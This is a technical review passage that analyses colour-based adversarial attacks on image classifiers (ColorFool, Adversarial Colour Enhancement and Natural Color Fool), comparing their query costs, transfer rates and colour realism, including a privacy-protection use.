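ColorFool sends the classifier one picture per trial and needs only the label in return, so it is a query-based black-box attack, like the hue-saturation attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, distinguishes attacks that need the score of every label from those that need only the final label, and treats the second kind as more restricted. The survey lists ColorFool separately, among attacks that do not measure pixel changes in the usual way, but ColorFool needs the same access as the label-only attacks.

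The drawback is that the attacker learns very little from a failed trial. Square Attack, one of the score-based methods in the survey, also changes an image randomly, but it keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to a mistake and builds on it. ColorFool can't do this because an unchanged label doesn't show whether the last colours came close to succeeding, and it draws new colours independently of the previous ones.

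Its success therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each recolouring of some photograph had a 1% chance of changing the label, 500 attempts would succeed 99.3% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, 500 attempts would succeed 39% of the time and 1,000 attempts 63%. (In reality the chance rises with n, because the shifts grow.)

The ColorFool paper does not give a value for N, but its plot of trial counts goes up to 1,000, which is also the maximum for the hue-saturation attack. If N is 1,000, the first few queries are wasted because they barely change the image. On the first trial, the colour of regions outside the four categories can shift by at most 0.13 units in a or b, and after rounding to whole RGB values the image is almost identical to the original.

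A thousand queries may not matter to an attacker with a local copy of the model, but against an online service they cost money and may look suspicious. Mahmood and Rathbun mention SurFree, another label-only attack, which can work with 500 queries or fewer. The comparison is rough because SurFree searches for small pixel changes and ColorFool for believable colours.

*GLoFool* (Agarla and Cavallaro, 2024), which presents a successor to ColorFool by one of the same researchers, offers a closer comparison. It tests a reduced version of the new attack that, like ColorFool, shifts a and b at random in each region and allows larger shifts as the trials go on. This version does not restrict colours to natural ranges and can run for up to 1,500 trials. Its successful attacks took an average of 358 trials on ResNet-18 and 632 on ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more accurate network.

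Zhao and colleagues compared ColorFool, which does not use gradients, with three recolouring attacks that do, including cAdv. With 500 trials per image against the Inception-v3 network, ColorFool changed the label of 60.2% of 1,000 photographs, taking 40 seconds for each. The other three attacks reached 88.7% to 93.0% in 12 to 15 seconds. Zhao and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because those three had full access to the network. They also ran their own attack, an adjustable colour filter, with random draws in place of gradients. Even with ten times as many trials, it was much weaker within the same limits, and it got worse as they added more adjustable numbers. ColorFool may be able to work with random draws partly because it has so few numbers to find.

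The 60.2% figure may reflect the number of trials more than ColorFool itself. Agarla and Cavallaro ran the original authors' program against the same type of network, also on the 1,000 photographs of the ImageNet-compatible set, and got 82.3%. They do not state how many trials they allowed. If they allowed the program's full N trials and N is 1,000, that is twice as many as Zhao and colleagues allowed, which could explain much of the gap.

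### The original experiments

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool on three collections:

- Private-Places365, with 50 photographs from each of 60 kinds of place that the organisers of a privacy challenge had classed as sensitive. The aim of that challenge was to stop software from working out where people were from the pictures they share online.
- The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.
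- ImageNet, with three photographs from each of its 1,000 classes.

They attacked ResNet50, ResNet18 (a smaller network of the same design) and AlexNet, which is older and less accurate. On the unaltered ImageNet photographs, these three were right 72.6%, 64.9% and 51.7% of the time. The researchers made a set of images on each network and then tried the images on all three. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs whose label changed:

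| Attack and network it was run on | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ResNet18 | Tested on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool, ResNet50 | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool, ResNet18 | 22.3% | 93.4% | 54.3% |
| ColorFool, AlexNet | 11.4% | 14.7% | 99.5% |
| Hue-saturation, ResNet50 | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| Hue-saturation, ResNet18 | 42.2% | 93.1% | 75.7% |
| Hue-saturation, AlexNet | 35.9% | 43.1% | 99.4% |

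When the attacker can query the network, ColorFool nearly always finds a recolouring that the network misclassifies, even with skin colours fixed and changes to sky, water and vegetation restricted. Success rates against ResNet50 were a little higher on the other two datasets, at 95.9% for Private-Places365 and 97.5% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence for the region rules, because a segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to find the sky reliably in an image 32 pixels wide.

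These networks are easier to fool than later ones. In tests by Agarla and Cavallaro, ColorFool changed the label on 93.0% of photographs for ResNet-18, 75.8% for a transformer called DeiT-B, and 50.7% for ConvNeXt-L. It also had to change the colours more for ConvNeXt-L, where the average distance in Lab between a pixel's old and new colour was 43.9 units, compared with 27.3 for ResNet-18. (The step of (−6, 4) in the lawn example is a distance of about 7.) Against a strong classifier, then, the attack runs through many trials, until n/N is large and barely limits the colour change. Agarla and Cavallaro report that the quality of ColorFool's images drops considerably in such cases.

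The transfer rates count every change of label, including a change from one wrong label to another. AlexNet misclassified 48.3% of the unaltered photographs. It probably had low confidence in many of those labels, so a modest change of colour could be enough to change them. An unknown and perhaps large part of the 59.2% may therefore be photographs that AlexNet had already misclassified before the recolouring.

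ColorFool still transferred much better than the attacks that limit changes to each pixel. One of these, the Basic Iterative Method, follows the gradient in small steps. Images made with it on ResNet50 changed the label on ResNet18 for 12.3% of photographs and on AlexNet for 8.7%. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that such an attack overfits, exploiting details of one network's parameters that other networks do not share, and that random colours avoid this. That is plausible, since ColorFool never uses the parameters. But its changes are also far larger, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of randomness from that of size.

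### Why the hue-saturation attack transferred better

The cruder hue-saturation attack did better than ColorFool on unseen networks. Images made on ResNet50 changed ResNet18's label 54.0% of the time with the hue-saturation attack and 34.8% with ColorFool. Across the three datasets, the hue-saturation attack led in 17 of the 18 pairings of different networks. The exception was CIFAR-10 images made on ResNet18 and tested on ResNet50.

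Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to where the colours change. The hue-saturation attack makes large changes all over the picture, including in the regions most informative to a classifier, some of which ColorFool protects. If they are right, ColorFool transfers less well because it keeps faces and skies believable.

Two of their own results fit poorly with the idea that the region rules explain ColorFool's weaker transfer. A version of ColorFool free to recolour everything transferred hardly better than the ordinary one. The gap between ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack also depends on the substitute network used to make the images. With ResNet50 as the substitute, the hue-saturation attack's success rate on ResNet18 is about one and a half times ColorFool's. With AlexNet, it is about three times ColorFool's on both of the other networks. The region rules are the same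 in each case, so they should not change the gap this much.

A simpler explanation is that ColorFool transfers less well mainly because its search stops at smaller colour changes. AlexNet is easy to fool, so ColorFool stops early, while n/N is small and the colours have barely changed. A change just large enough to fool AlexNet is unlikely to fool ResNet50. The hue-saturation attack may change the colours greatly even when its first attempt fools AlexNet, and these larger changes can fool other networks too. This would also help to explain why, as Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues note, images made on a strong classifier transfer well to a weak one but not the other way round.

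Zhao and colleagues found that the ColorFool images they made against Inception-v3 succeeded more often on AlexNet (69.6%) than on Inception-v3 itself (60.2%). Images that failed to fool Inception-v3 may partly explain this. When 500 trials are not enough, the search ends with the colour shifts at full scale. If the final image stays in the test set, it will have very strong colours, and AlexNet may well misclassify it.

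One way to test the effect of early stopping is to continue the search after its first success. Agarla and Cavallaro did this with GLoFool, which combines random shifts in each region with ordinary photo filters. They kept the third adversarial image instead of the first. For images made on ConvNeXt-L, the success rate on DeiT-B rose from 42.1% to 48.3%, but for images made on ResNet-18 it hardly changed on any other network. Stopping early seems to reduce transfer at least sometimes, but the third success often comes soon after the first, so this test often extends the search only slightly. Comparing ColorFool and the hue-saturation attack with equally large colour changes would be more informative.

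### Repeating the attack on the same photograph

ColorFool chooses colours at random, so its results on the same photograph can vary between runs. To measure this variation, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet photographs from different classes, with ResNet50 as the target. They plot success rates between 90% and 100%. For the photographs on which every run succeeded, the median number of trials was low and varied little.

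However, a test on thirteen photographs provides little information about those that are difficult to attack. The attack failed on 8.3% of photographs in the whole ImageNet set. If it nearly always fails on most of these, a random sample of thirteen would include none of them about one time in three. The test shows that the attack behaves steadily on photographs that are easy to attack, but the others need the most queries.

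Most runs on a given photograph also ended with the same wrong label. This is a little unexpected if the attack works through links between colours and classes, because random colours should then produce a variety of labels. Perhaps one other label scored almost as high as the original label from the start, and almost any disturbance is enough to rank it first. Or perhaps only one direction of colour change works for each photograph, so the successful runs all end with similar colours. Comparing the final colours of the 500 runs, and checking whether the new label already ranked second for the original photograph, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

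## Adversarial Colour Enhancement: an optimised photo filter and its region-based version

ColorFool draws colours at random and makes almost no use of failed trials. Adversarial Colour Enhancement follows the classifier's gradients, as cAdv does, but replaces cAdv's colorization network with the much simpler colour curve of a photo-editing program. In *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) use an optimiser to adjust these curves until the classifier's label changes. Because people often filter their photographs, the researchers expect the results to look unsuspicious even when the colours have visibly changed.

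### The curve

A colour curve maps each value of a colour channel to a new value. On a graph with old values on the horizontal axis and new values on the vertical axis, a straight diagonal leaves the photograph unchanged. Raising the left end of the red curve adds red to pixels that had little of it.

Retouchers draw smooth curves. *Exposure* (2017), which presents a program that learns to retouch photographs, approximates them with straight pieces so that an optimiser can compute gradients easily. Zhao and colleagues adopted this version. They scale each channel to run from 0 to 1, divide that range into K equal pieces, and give each piece a number θ, the amount by which the curve rises over it. For a value x in the k-th piece:

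F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) × θₖ

The θs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The sum of the earlier θs gives the height at which the piece begins, and Kx − (k − 1) is how far along the piece x lies. The slope of a piece is K times its θ. Every θ is initially 1/K, so every slope is initially 1 and F(x) = x.

Suppose K is 4 and the pieces rise by 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. For x = 0.40, Kx is 1.6, so x lies six tenths of the way along the second piece:

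F(0.40) = 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38

The same curve takes 0.60 to 0.62. It darkens the darker half of the range and lightens the lighter half, which increases contrast.

The filter applies a separate curve to each of the red, green and blue channels. (The paper counts K parameters in total but also describes the channels as independent, so K is presumably the number per channel.) Separate curves let the filter tint grey pixels, which would stay grey if all three channels shared one curve. For example, a red curve with rises of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 changes a red value from 120 to 144. If the other two curves stay straight, a grey wall of (120, 120, 120) becomes a dull pink (144, 120, 120), and a light blue sky of (120, 170, 220) turns slightly violet.

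Because the rises add up to 1, the curve runs from 0 to 1, so pure black and pure white stay the same and no value needs clipping. The curve also never falls, so a pixel with more red than another cannot end up with less. But the filter can change lightness, which cAdv and ColorFool are designed to keep fixed.

The basic method applies the same filter to the whole image, regardless of a pixel's position or what it shows, so a face and a brick wall with the same colours change in the same way. The only colour prior is the shape of the curve.

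That shape alone is a weak restriction. A red curve that rises almost entirely in its first piece, with green and blue curves that rise almost entirely in their last, would turn a mid-grey wall bright red. For the result to look natural, the curves must also stay near the diagonal. *Exposure* reports that retouchers' curves usually do, and that eight pieces are enough for typical ones. Zhao and colleagues use 64 pieces, each covering only four of the 256 levels, and don't require neighbouring pieces to rise by similar amounts, so the attack can produce more jagged curves than a retoucher would draw.

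### How gradient descent bends the curve

The attack minimises a misclassification term plus a penalty for leaving the diagonal:

f(F(x)) + λ × [(θ₁ − 1/K)² + … + (θ_K − 1/K)²]

Here x is the whole photograph. The term f, taken from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, is the classifier's raw score for the original label minus its highest score for any other label. It has a floor, which stops the optimiser from lowering f further once another label leads by enough. If "cat" is the original label and scores 12, and the runner-up scores 9, f is 3, and the label changes once f drops below 0. λ weights the penalty. In the four-piece example, each θ differs from 0.25 by 0.05, so the squares add up to 0.01, and with λ = 5 the penalty is 0.05.

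At first all the curves are straight. At each step the program computes the gradient back through the classifier, as cAdv does, but uses it to adjust the θs instead of colour hints. It takes at most 500 steps and stops early if the loss no longer improves. Zhao and colleagues report that it takes about 2 seconds per image on one graphics processor when it processes the photographs in batches.

Without the penalty, the attack succeeded more often but produced unrealistic colours. With λ = 10, it did not reach its full strength, and the researchers chose λ = 5. Using more pieces raised the success rate slightly, which they attributed to the attack's greater freedom. However, the penalty for any given curve shrinks as the number of pieces, K, grows. With 64 pieces, the penalty for the example curve is 0.003 instead of 0.05. Raising K while keeping λ the same therefore also constrains the attack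 less, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Tests on objects and scenes

Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 photographs from a collection with ImageNet labels, made for a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. They made a set of images on each of five classifiers and tried every set on all five:

| Made on | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
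| AlexNet | 99.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| ResNet50 | 48.5% | 98.3% | 15.8% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| VGG19 | 39.5% | 11.3% | 98.5% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 46.5% | 18.5% | 15.2% | 98.4% | 5.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 93.2% |

The transfer rates include only photographs that both networks labelled the same before the attack. This removes most of the problem with clean error, because photographs that only the second network misclassified before the attack cannot raise the rate.

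An attacker with full access to a network can fool it on nearly every photograph by adjusting three colour curves, but few of the resulting images fool networks other than AlexNet. Images made on AlexNet transfer worst, perhaps because the search stops early, as with ColorFool.

The 93.2% on Inception-v3 is well above ColorFool's rate on the same photographs, which Zhao and colleagues report as 64.6% with 1,000 trials and 65.4% with 1,500. Since 500 more trials raised the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, the number of trials seems to explain little of the gap between their earlier result for ColorFool and the 82.3% that Agarla and Cavallaro obtained.

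On 600 photographs of places, the attack fooled three scene classifiers 99.0% to 100% of the time. Images made to fool one classifier also fooled another 12.3% to 49.0% of the time, and AlexNet was again the easiest to fool.

### A hard bound in place of the penalty

A penalty discourages large changes but does not rule them out. The attack may need to bend the curves only slightly for one photograph and drastically for another, and λ is little help in predicting which. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) replace the penalty with a hard bound in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*. In a later version of the paper, they call the bounded attack Adversarial Color Filter.

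After each step, the program clips every θ to the range from 1/K to ε/K. It then divides each θ by the sum of all of them, so that the curve still ends at 1. The steepest piece can therefore be at most ε times as steep as the flattest, and no piece can become flat. The four-piece curve above satisfies any ε of 1.5 or more, because 0.30 is 1.5 times 0.20.

The usual setting, ε = 16, permits large colour changes. For example, a curve that is as steep as the bound permits over its first fifth, and as flat as the bound permits over the rest, raises a dark value of 51 to about 204. The researchers chose 16 to balance the attack's strength against the look of the pictures.

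The bound lets researchers measure a classifier's robustness to curve adjustments much as they measure its robustness to small pixel changes. The attacker fixes a set of permitted curves, records how often an optimiser finds a harmful one, and repeats this with a larger set. Zhao and colleagues found that success rose as they increased ε or K, and levelled off within about 100 optimisation steps. A defender can also train a network on attacks within a chosen bound. The network they trained with ε = 8 resisted attacks less well as the bound loosened.

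The bound limits the same property of the curve for any number of pieces, whereas λ does not. But it does not measure how much a picture visibly changes, which also depends on the picture's tones. A curve that reshapes the middle of the range transforms a picture full of mid-tones but hardly alters one that is mostly black and white.

The bounded attack also provides a rough test of whether larger colour changes transfer better, since it uses the same filter on the same photographs. These are the results for images made on Inception-v3, with the largest change to any colour value on the scale from 0 to 255:

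| Version | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, K = 64, λ = 5 | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 46 |
| Bound, K = 32, ε = 8 | 80.0% | 51.8% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 24.0% | 77 |
| Bound, K = 64, ε = 16 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 37.0% | 30.2% | 29.0% | 90 |

The bounded versions fool Inception-v3 less often but transfer much better, and they change the colours about twice as much. This supports the idea that the size of the colour change strongly affects transfer. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the bounded attack also uses a different optimiser and fewer steps.

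### A separate filter for each region

Zhao and colleagues also sketch a version, inspired by cAdv and ColorFool, that takes the image's content into account by giving each region its own filter. It can then make large colour changes in regions where many colours would look realistic.

The regions come from panoptic segmentation, which differs from semantic segmentation in also separating individual objects of the same kind. Each region n has a mask Mₙ, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, its own set of θs, and a weight wₙ. The attack minimises the sum, over all regions, of:

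J(Fₙ(x × Mₙ)) + λ × wₙ × [(θₙ₁ − 1/K)² + … + (θₙ_K − 1/K)²]

J is the misclassification loss, and the weights add to 1. Every region has the same kind of curve and the same starting point, so only the weights differ between regions before optimisation. Suppose a cat has a weight of 0.9 and the blanket under it has a weight of 0.1. With λ = 5, bending the cat's curve as in the four-piece example adds 0.045 to the loss, while bending the blanket's curve equally adds 0.005. The optimiser will therefore tend to recolour the blanket.

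This restriction is milder than ColorFool's. The cat can take any colour, so the optimiser can still recolour it if recolouring the blanket does not change the label. The weights also contain no information about which colours suit a blanket.

The paper also gives no rule for choosing the weights. Someone has to choose one for each kind of object the segmentation network can find, deciding, for example, that a cat's colours should change less than a blanket's. cAdv's entropy measure might do this automatically, since it estimates how many colours an area could plausibly have.

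The printed formula leaves it somewhat unclear which image the classifier receives. Read literally, it computes a loss for each region alone, with the rest of the picture black, and adds up the losses. But a blanket and a cat that each fool the classifier on a black background may not fool it when they appear together. Perhaps the researchers meant the loss to apply to the reassembled picture. That would be easy to compute, because every curve leaves black unchanged and the filtered regions can be added together.

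Separate filters also bring back a weakness of ColorFool that a single filter for the whole image avoids. If the segmentation network assigns the cat's tail to the blanket, the tail gets the blanket's curve, and a seam appears in the fur.

Zhao and colleagues give only example pictures for the region-based version, with no success rate, transfer rate or quality score. They show two successful attacks on one photograph of a cat and a blanket, one that limits colour changes more on the cat and one that limits them more on the blanket. They find the first more realistic because blankets come in many colours. The later paper on Adversarial Color Filter still lists constraints adapted to image content as a future improvement, so all the success rates above are for attacks that apply one filter to the whole image.

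### Imitating popular filters

The other extension leaves the regions aside and changes what the attack tries to stay close to. The program first applies a ready-made Instagram filter to the photograph. The optimiser then bends the curves to fool the classifier while keeping the result close to the filtered copy:

f(F(x)) + λ × (squared distance between F(x) and the filtered copy)

The penalty now applies to pixel values instead of θs and is meant to produce an attractive style. A curve can imitate such a style only partly. It cannot darken the corners of a picture, because it ignores position, and it cannot turn a colourful picture black and white, because that requires mixing the channels.

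The first paper illustrates this version with pictures in the Hefe and Gotham styles. In the longer paper, Zhao and colleagues test two others, Nashville and Toaster, and report success rates of 93.2% and 93.8% on Inception-v3. Applying just the Instagram filters lowered accuracy by only 13.4% and 12.2%, so the style alone does not explain the attack's success.

The style may explain much more of the transfer. Style-guided images made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121 only 17% to 22% of the time. If the plain filters fool those networks about as often as they fool Inception-v3, the style could account for more than half of these transfers. Testing the plain filters on all the networks would show whether it does.

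### Filters that protect privacy

Attractive filters matter because Zhao and colleagues wanted to use the attack to benefit people in photographs, by keeping software from recognising sensitive places. This is also the aim of the Pixel Privacy task, the challenge behind one of ColorFool's test collections and part of the MediaEval series of shared research challenges. Choi and colleagues, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, had already found in 2017 that popular photo enhancements can make automatic estimates of a picture's location less accurate. People willingly share filtered photographs, so using a filter that also misleads the software would be little trouble for them.

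The 600 place photographs come from this task, with ten from each of its 60 kinds of place. Someone posting a picture seldom has access to the software that later analyses it, so transfer is the relevant measure. The bounded attack transferred better here than on objects. Images made to fool one of ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet161 also fooled another 47% to 62% of the time. The software may therefore still recognise the scene in roughly half of a user's pictures.

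A changed label may also protect privacy less than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scene classifiers are easier to fool because similar kinds of place share many features. But an attack that only changes "bedroom" to "hotel room" counts as a success while hiding very little. A targeted attack towards an unrelated scene would be a stricter test of privacy.

In 2020 the task addressed another kind of misuse, in which companies take good photographs from the web for advertising. Entrants had to lower the score that an automatic quality model gave a picture while keeping the picture attractive to people. In *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, Zhao (2020) submitted four sets of images from the bounded attack and one from the style-guided attack. The attacks reduced the model's accuracy on 550 images to between 22% and 50%, but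 made the pictures less appealing. The failures had excessive colour, and the style-guided attack did not reach its intended style because the optimisation had to prioritise lowering the score. Zhao suggests that the quality model relies mainly on fine detail, which a smooth change of colour barely affects.

NIMA, a network that scores a picture's quality without seeing the original, was also hard to fool this way. The later version of the longer paper reports a test on 1,000 photographs that people had rated highly, in which the plain Nashville and Toaster filters pushed NIMA's score below the threshold for high quality less than 2% of the time. The style-guided attacks did so 25.6% and 39.3% of the time, and pixel-bounded attacks always succeeded. The quality models withstood colour curves much better than the object and scene classifiers did, even though the attacker had full access to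 NIMA.

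## Natural Color Fool: colours borrowed from real photographs

A photo filter doesn't account for which colours suit a lawn or a face, and ColorFool relies only on rules its designers wrote by hand for four kinds of region. Yuan and colleagues object that such rules depend on intuition, which varies from person to person. They also argue that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they kept images natural by limiting the colour changes.

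Natural Color Fool takes its colours from a library of those that skies, lawns, cars and other things had in real photographs. For each kind of thing in the image under attack, it picks one entry from the library, then recolours the image to match the mixture of those entries. It does all this on a substitute model and never queries the target model.

### The library

The idea for the library comes from photo editing. Afifi, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Image Recoloring Based on Object Color Distributions*, wanted a program that offers users striking new versions of a picture without turning the sky green. They started from the training images of ADE20K. For each of its 150 classes, their program takes three steps:

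1. It reduces every object of that class to a palette of 20 colours, and records the share of the object's pixels that each colour covers.
2. It measures how different each palette is from every other.
3. It groups similar palettes until 20 clusters remain.

The second step uses the earth mover's distance. If each palette is a set of piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Suppose one sky is entirely blue, and another is 70% the same blue and 30% an orange that lies 80 units away. Turning the first into the second means moving 0.3 of the earth by 80 units, so the earth mover's distance is 24.

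The third step is hierarchical clustering. Each object starts in its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For skies, Afifi and colleagues describe three main groups of colours: blue for daytime, yellow and red for dusk or dawn, and dark for night. ColorFool's rule allows only the blue group.

Yuan and colleagues build their library in the same way but keep only one randomly chosen object from each cluster. They don't average the clusters because the average of several real colour schemes may not look natural. With 150 classes and 20 clusters in each, the library holds 3,000 colour distributions.

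This makes the colour prior much richer than ColorFool's table of ranges, but it is still coarse. Each cluster supplies one distribution however many objects it contains, so the attack can draw a rare colouring as easily as a common one, and both count as natural. The classes are also broad. ADE20K has a single "animal" class, so a frog and a horse share the same 20 distributions, while ImageNet separates over a hundred breeds of dog.

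### Drawing colours and mixing them

The attack starts by running a segmentation network on the photograph. For each class the network finds, the attack draws one of the 20 distributions at random. A picture with three classes has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations, and one with five has 3.2 million.

The attack omits a safeguard in the original recolouring program. Afifi and colleagues first choose the main object in the picture and one of its clusters. They then take the other objects' colours from photographs in that cluster, so the colour of grass under a dusk sky comes from photographs with similar skies. Yuan and colleagues draw colours for each class separately, so a sunset sky can appear with a lawn lit by the midday sun, even though they describe the library's colours as "natural and coordinated".

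The attack then combines the draws into a single target distribution, H, weighting each class by its share of the photograph:

H = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here c₁ is the distribution drawn for the first class and w₁ is the fraction of pixels in that class. If the sky fills 60% of the picture, the lawn 30% and a person 10%, then 60% of the target consists of the colours drawn for the sky. The program turns H into an unordered collection of pixels. Their order doesn't matter because the next step needs only the target's average colour and how its colours vary.

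### Matching the mean and covariance

The attack recolours the photograph using a method from film post-production, where shots taken at different times of day need matching colours. In *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer*, Pitié and Kokaram treat a picture as a cloud of points in three-dimensional colour space. They move and stretch this cloud so that its mean and covariance match those of another picture.

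The mean is the average colour, which is three numbers. The covariance matrix, Σ, contains the variance of each channel and the covariances between channels, which measure, for example, whether lighter pixels also tend to be yellower. Natural Color Fool computes both in Lab and changes every pixel by the same formula:

new colour = T × (old colour − photograph's mean) + target's mean

T is a matrix of three rows and three columns. To give the new picture the target's covariance, it has to satisfy:

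T Σₓ Tᵀ = Σ_H

where Σₓ is the covariance of the photograph, Σ_H that of the target, and Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. Many matrices satisfy this equation. Some of them produce the right overall proportions of colours in the wrong places, for example by exchanging black and white. Pitié and Kokaram choose the matrix that moves the colours least, as measured by the average squared distance between each pixel's old and new colour. This is a case of the Monge–Kantorovich problem, which asks for the cheapest way of moving a mass from one arrangement to another, and the solution is:

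T = Σₓ^(−1/2) × (Σₓ^(1/2) Σ_H Σₓ^(1/2))^(1/2) × Σₓ^(−1/2)

The power 1/2 means the square root of a matrix, and −1/2 the inverse of that square root.

With one channel, the formula reduces to a ratio of standard deviations. Suppose a channel of the photograph has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, and the target has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 12. The variances are 64 and 144, so:

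T = 1/8 × √(8 × 144 × 8) × 1/8 = 96/64 = 1.5

A pixel with a value of 18 lies 8 above the old mean. It will now lie 1.5 × 8 = 12 above the new one:

1.5 × (18 − 10) + 30 = 42

A factor of −1.5 would also produce a standard deviation of 12, but the rule of least movement excludes it. It would reverse the order of the values, leaving 18 unchanged and turning 2 into 42.

According to Pitié and Kokaram, their solution therefore keeps the brightest parts of a picture the brightest. This always holds for one channel but can fail for three, because the matrix mixes them. Suppose T adds half of b to L and half of L to b without otherwise scaling any channel, and the old and new means are the same. A grey pixel with L = 50 and b = 0 starts out lighter than a yellowish one with L = 45 and b = 20, but ends up 5 units darker than it.

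Natural Color Fool can change lightness, since L is one of the three channels it transforms. In this respect, it resembles Adversarial Colour Enhancement more than cAdv or ColorFool. It also lacks the fixed end points of a colour curve. For example, if the mean lightness stays at 50 and the factor for L is 1.5, a pixel with L = 90 would become 110, which is lighter than white, so the program must clip it.

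### Choosing, adjusting and repeating

A random target may do nothing to the classifier, so the attack makes 50 targets, recolours the photograph with each, and runs the substitute model on all 50 results. It keeps the one with the highest value of:

highest score for any wrong label − score for the right label

A positive value means that the substitute model misclassifies the image. The comparison is the same as in Adversarial Colour Enhancement, but with the sign reversed and no cut-off. It has no term for how the image looks, so the attack relies on the library and the colour map to keep images natural.

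The attack then adjusts the matrix T through what Yuan and colleagues call neighbourhood search. In each of 15 steps, it backpropagates through the substitute model to get the gradient for T's nine entries, then moves each entry up or down by about 0.013. A momentum term carries part of each gradient over to the next step, so that an entry doesn't change direction at every small fluctuation. No entry may change by more than 0.2 in total, which is the sum of 15 steps in the same direction.

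In the one-channel example, the factor can range from 1.3 to 1.7, so the pixel that became 42 can instead become any value from 40.4 to 43.6. A pixel at the old mean does not move, because the adjustment does not change the target's mean. Pixels farther from the old mean can shift more, by up to 8 for a pixel 40 units away.

With three channels, the changes can add up. Suppose a pixel is 20 units lighter than the average, 10 units redder and 30 units bluer. Changing only the entry that multiplies b in the calculation of a can shift the pixel's a by 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the changes to all three entries in that row shift a in the same direction, it can move by 0.2 × (20 + 10 + 30) = 12. If the same happens in the other two rows, the pixel moves by 12 in every channel, a distance of about 21 in Lab. That would be easy to see with the two versions side by side, but the gradient will seldom push all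 nine entries in the direction that affects one particular pixel most. Yuan and colleagues see no perceptual difference between their examples with and without the adjustment, but they did not measure this.

The limit of 0.2 is also absolute, so it can change small factors proportionally more than large ones. A factor of 1.5 changes by at most 13%. But if a vivid photograph gets a dull target, the factor for a channel may be only 0.1, and the adjustment can triple it or take it to −0.1, which reverses the order that the original formula was meant to preserve. Few people would notice the reversal, because the contrast in that channel would be so weak.

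Finally, the attack repeats the whole procedure 10 times, each time with 50 new draws, and returns the version with the highest score difference. Gradient steps search only near one target, and a better one may lie elsewhere. When Yuan and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 repeats, the success rate levelled off at about 10 repeats.

One photograph therefore costs:

50 × 10 = 500 trial images

15 × 10 = 150 gradient steps

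Segmentation adds to this. In Yuan and colleagues' published program, the user prepares the masks and each picture's colour options in advance. The researchers say they left running time out of the paper for lack of space.

The number of trials is of the same order as ColorFool's, but they all run on the attacker's own computer. Even if a photograph fools the substitute on the first draw, Natural Color Fool still completes the other 499 draws and all the gradient steps, and the final image tends to fool the substitute by a wide margin.

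### One colour map for the whole picture

Yuan and colleagues write that their formula "approximately replaces the color distribution of each semantic class" with the one drawn for it. However, the algorithm uses the regions only to compose the target. It then computes one matrix and one pair of means for the entire photograph and applies them to every pixel, so the sky and the lawn are not recoloured separately with the colours drawn for each. The map consists of 12 numbers, nine in the matrix and three for the new mean, no matter how many regions the picture has. *ReToMe-VA* (2024), which presents an attack on video classifiers, accurately describes the method in terms of a "fused color distribution" and a transfer matrix.

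The mean and covariance of the mixture contain no record of which class contributed which colour, so the map can deliver the colours to the wrong places. Suppose a photograph is half blue sky and half green lawn, each almost even in colour. The program draws a sunset for the sky and frosted grass for the lawn. For two such regions of equal size, the least-movement map either gives both their intended colours or exchanges them, whichever moves the colours less. In this case it exchanges them:

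| Region | Original (L, a, b) | Drawn from the library | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (75, −3, −30) | (70, 25, 40) | (60, −3, 10) |
| Lawn | (50, −25, 30) | (60, −3, 10) | (70, 25, 40) |

The sky takes on the dull tone of frosted grass, and the lawn turns sunset orange. The program drew both colours from real photographs, and each suited the class it was drawn for. The cause is easy to see in b, the blue-yellow channel, where the sky was already bluer than the lawn. Making the sky yellower than the lawn would reverse their order, which takes a larger colour change than keeping it.

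Nor does the attack protect skin, as ColorFool does. Suppose a face covers a tenth of a photograph and a patterned wall covers the rest. The face has an a of 15. The wall has an average a of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The program draws a green wall, with an average of −30 and the same standard deviation, and for the person it happens to draw exactly the colours that the face already has. Taking a on its own, the photograph has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 9.95, while the target has a mean of −25.5 and a standard deviation of 16.5. The factor is about 1.66, and the face ends up at:

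1.66 × (15 − 6) − 25.5 = −10.6

That is greener than neutral. The library supplied a natural skin colour, but the same colour map had to fit both the wall and the face, and the wall is nine times larger.

These examples are simplified, and results may be better or worse for a real photograph with many colours, but they show that the library doesn't guarantee natural colours in any particular region. The search may even make unnatural colours more common in the final images, because it keeps whichever of 500 recolourings misleads the substitute most, and an orange lawn is probably more misleading than a frosted one.

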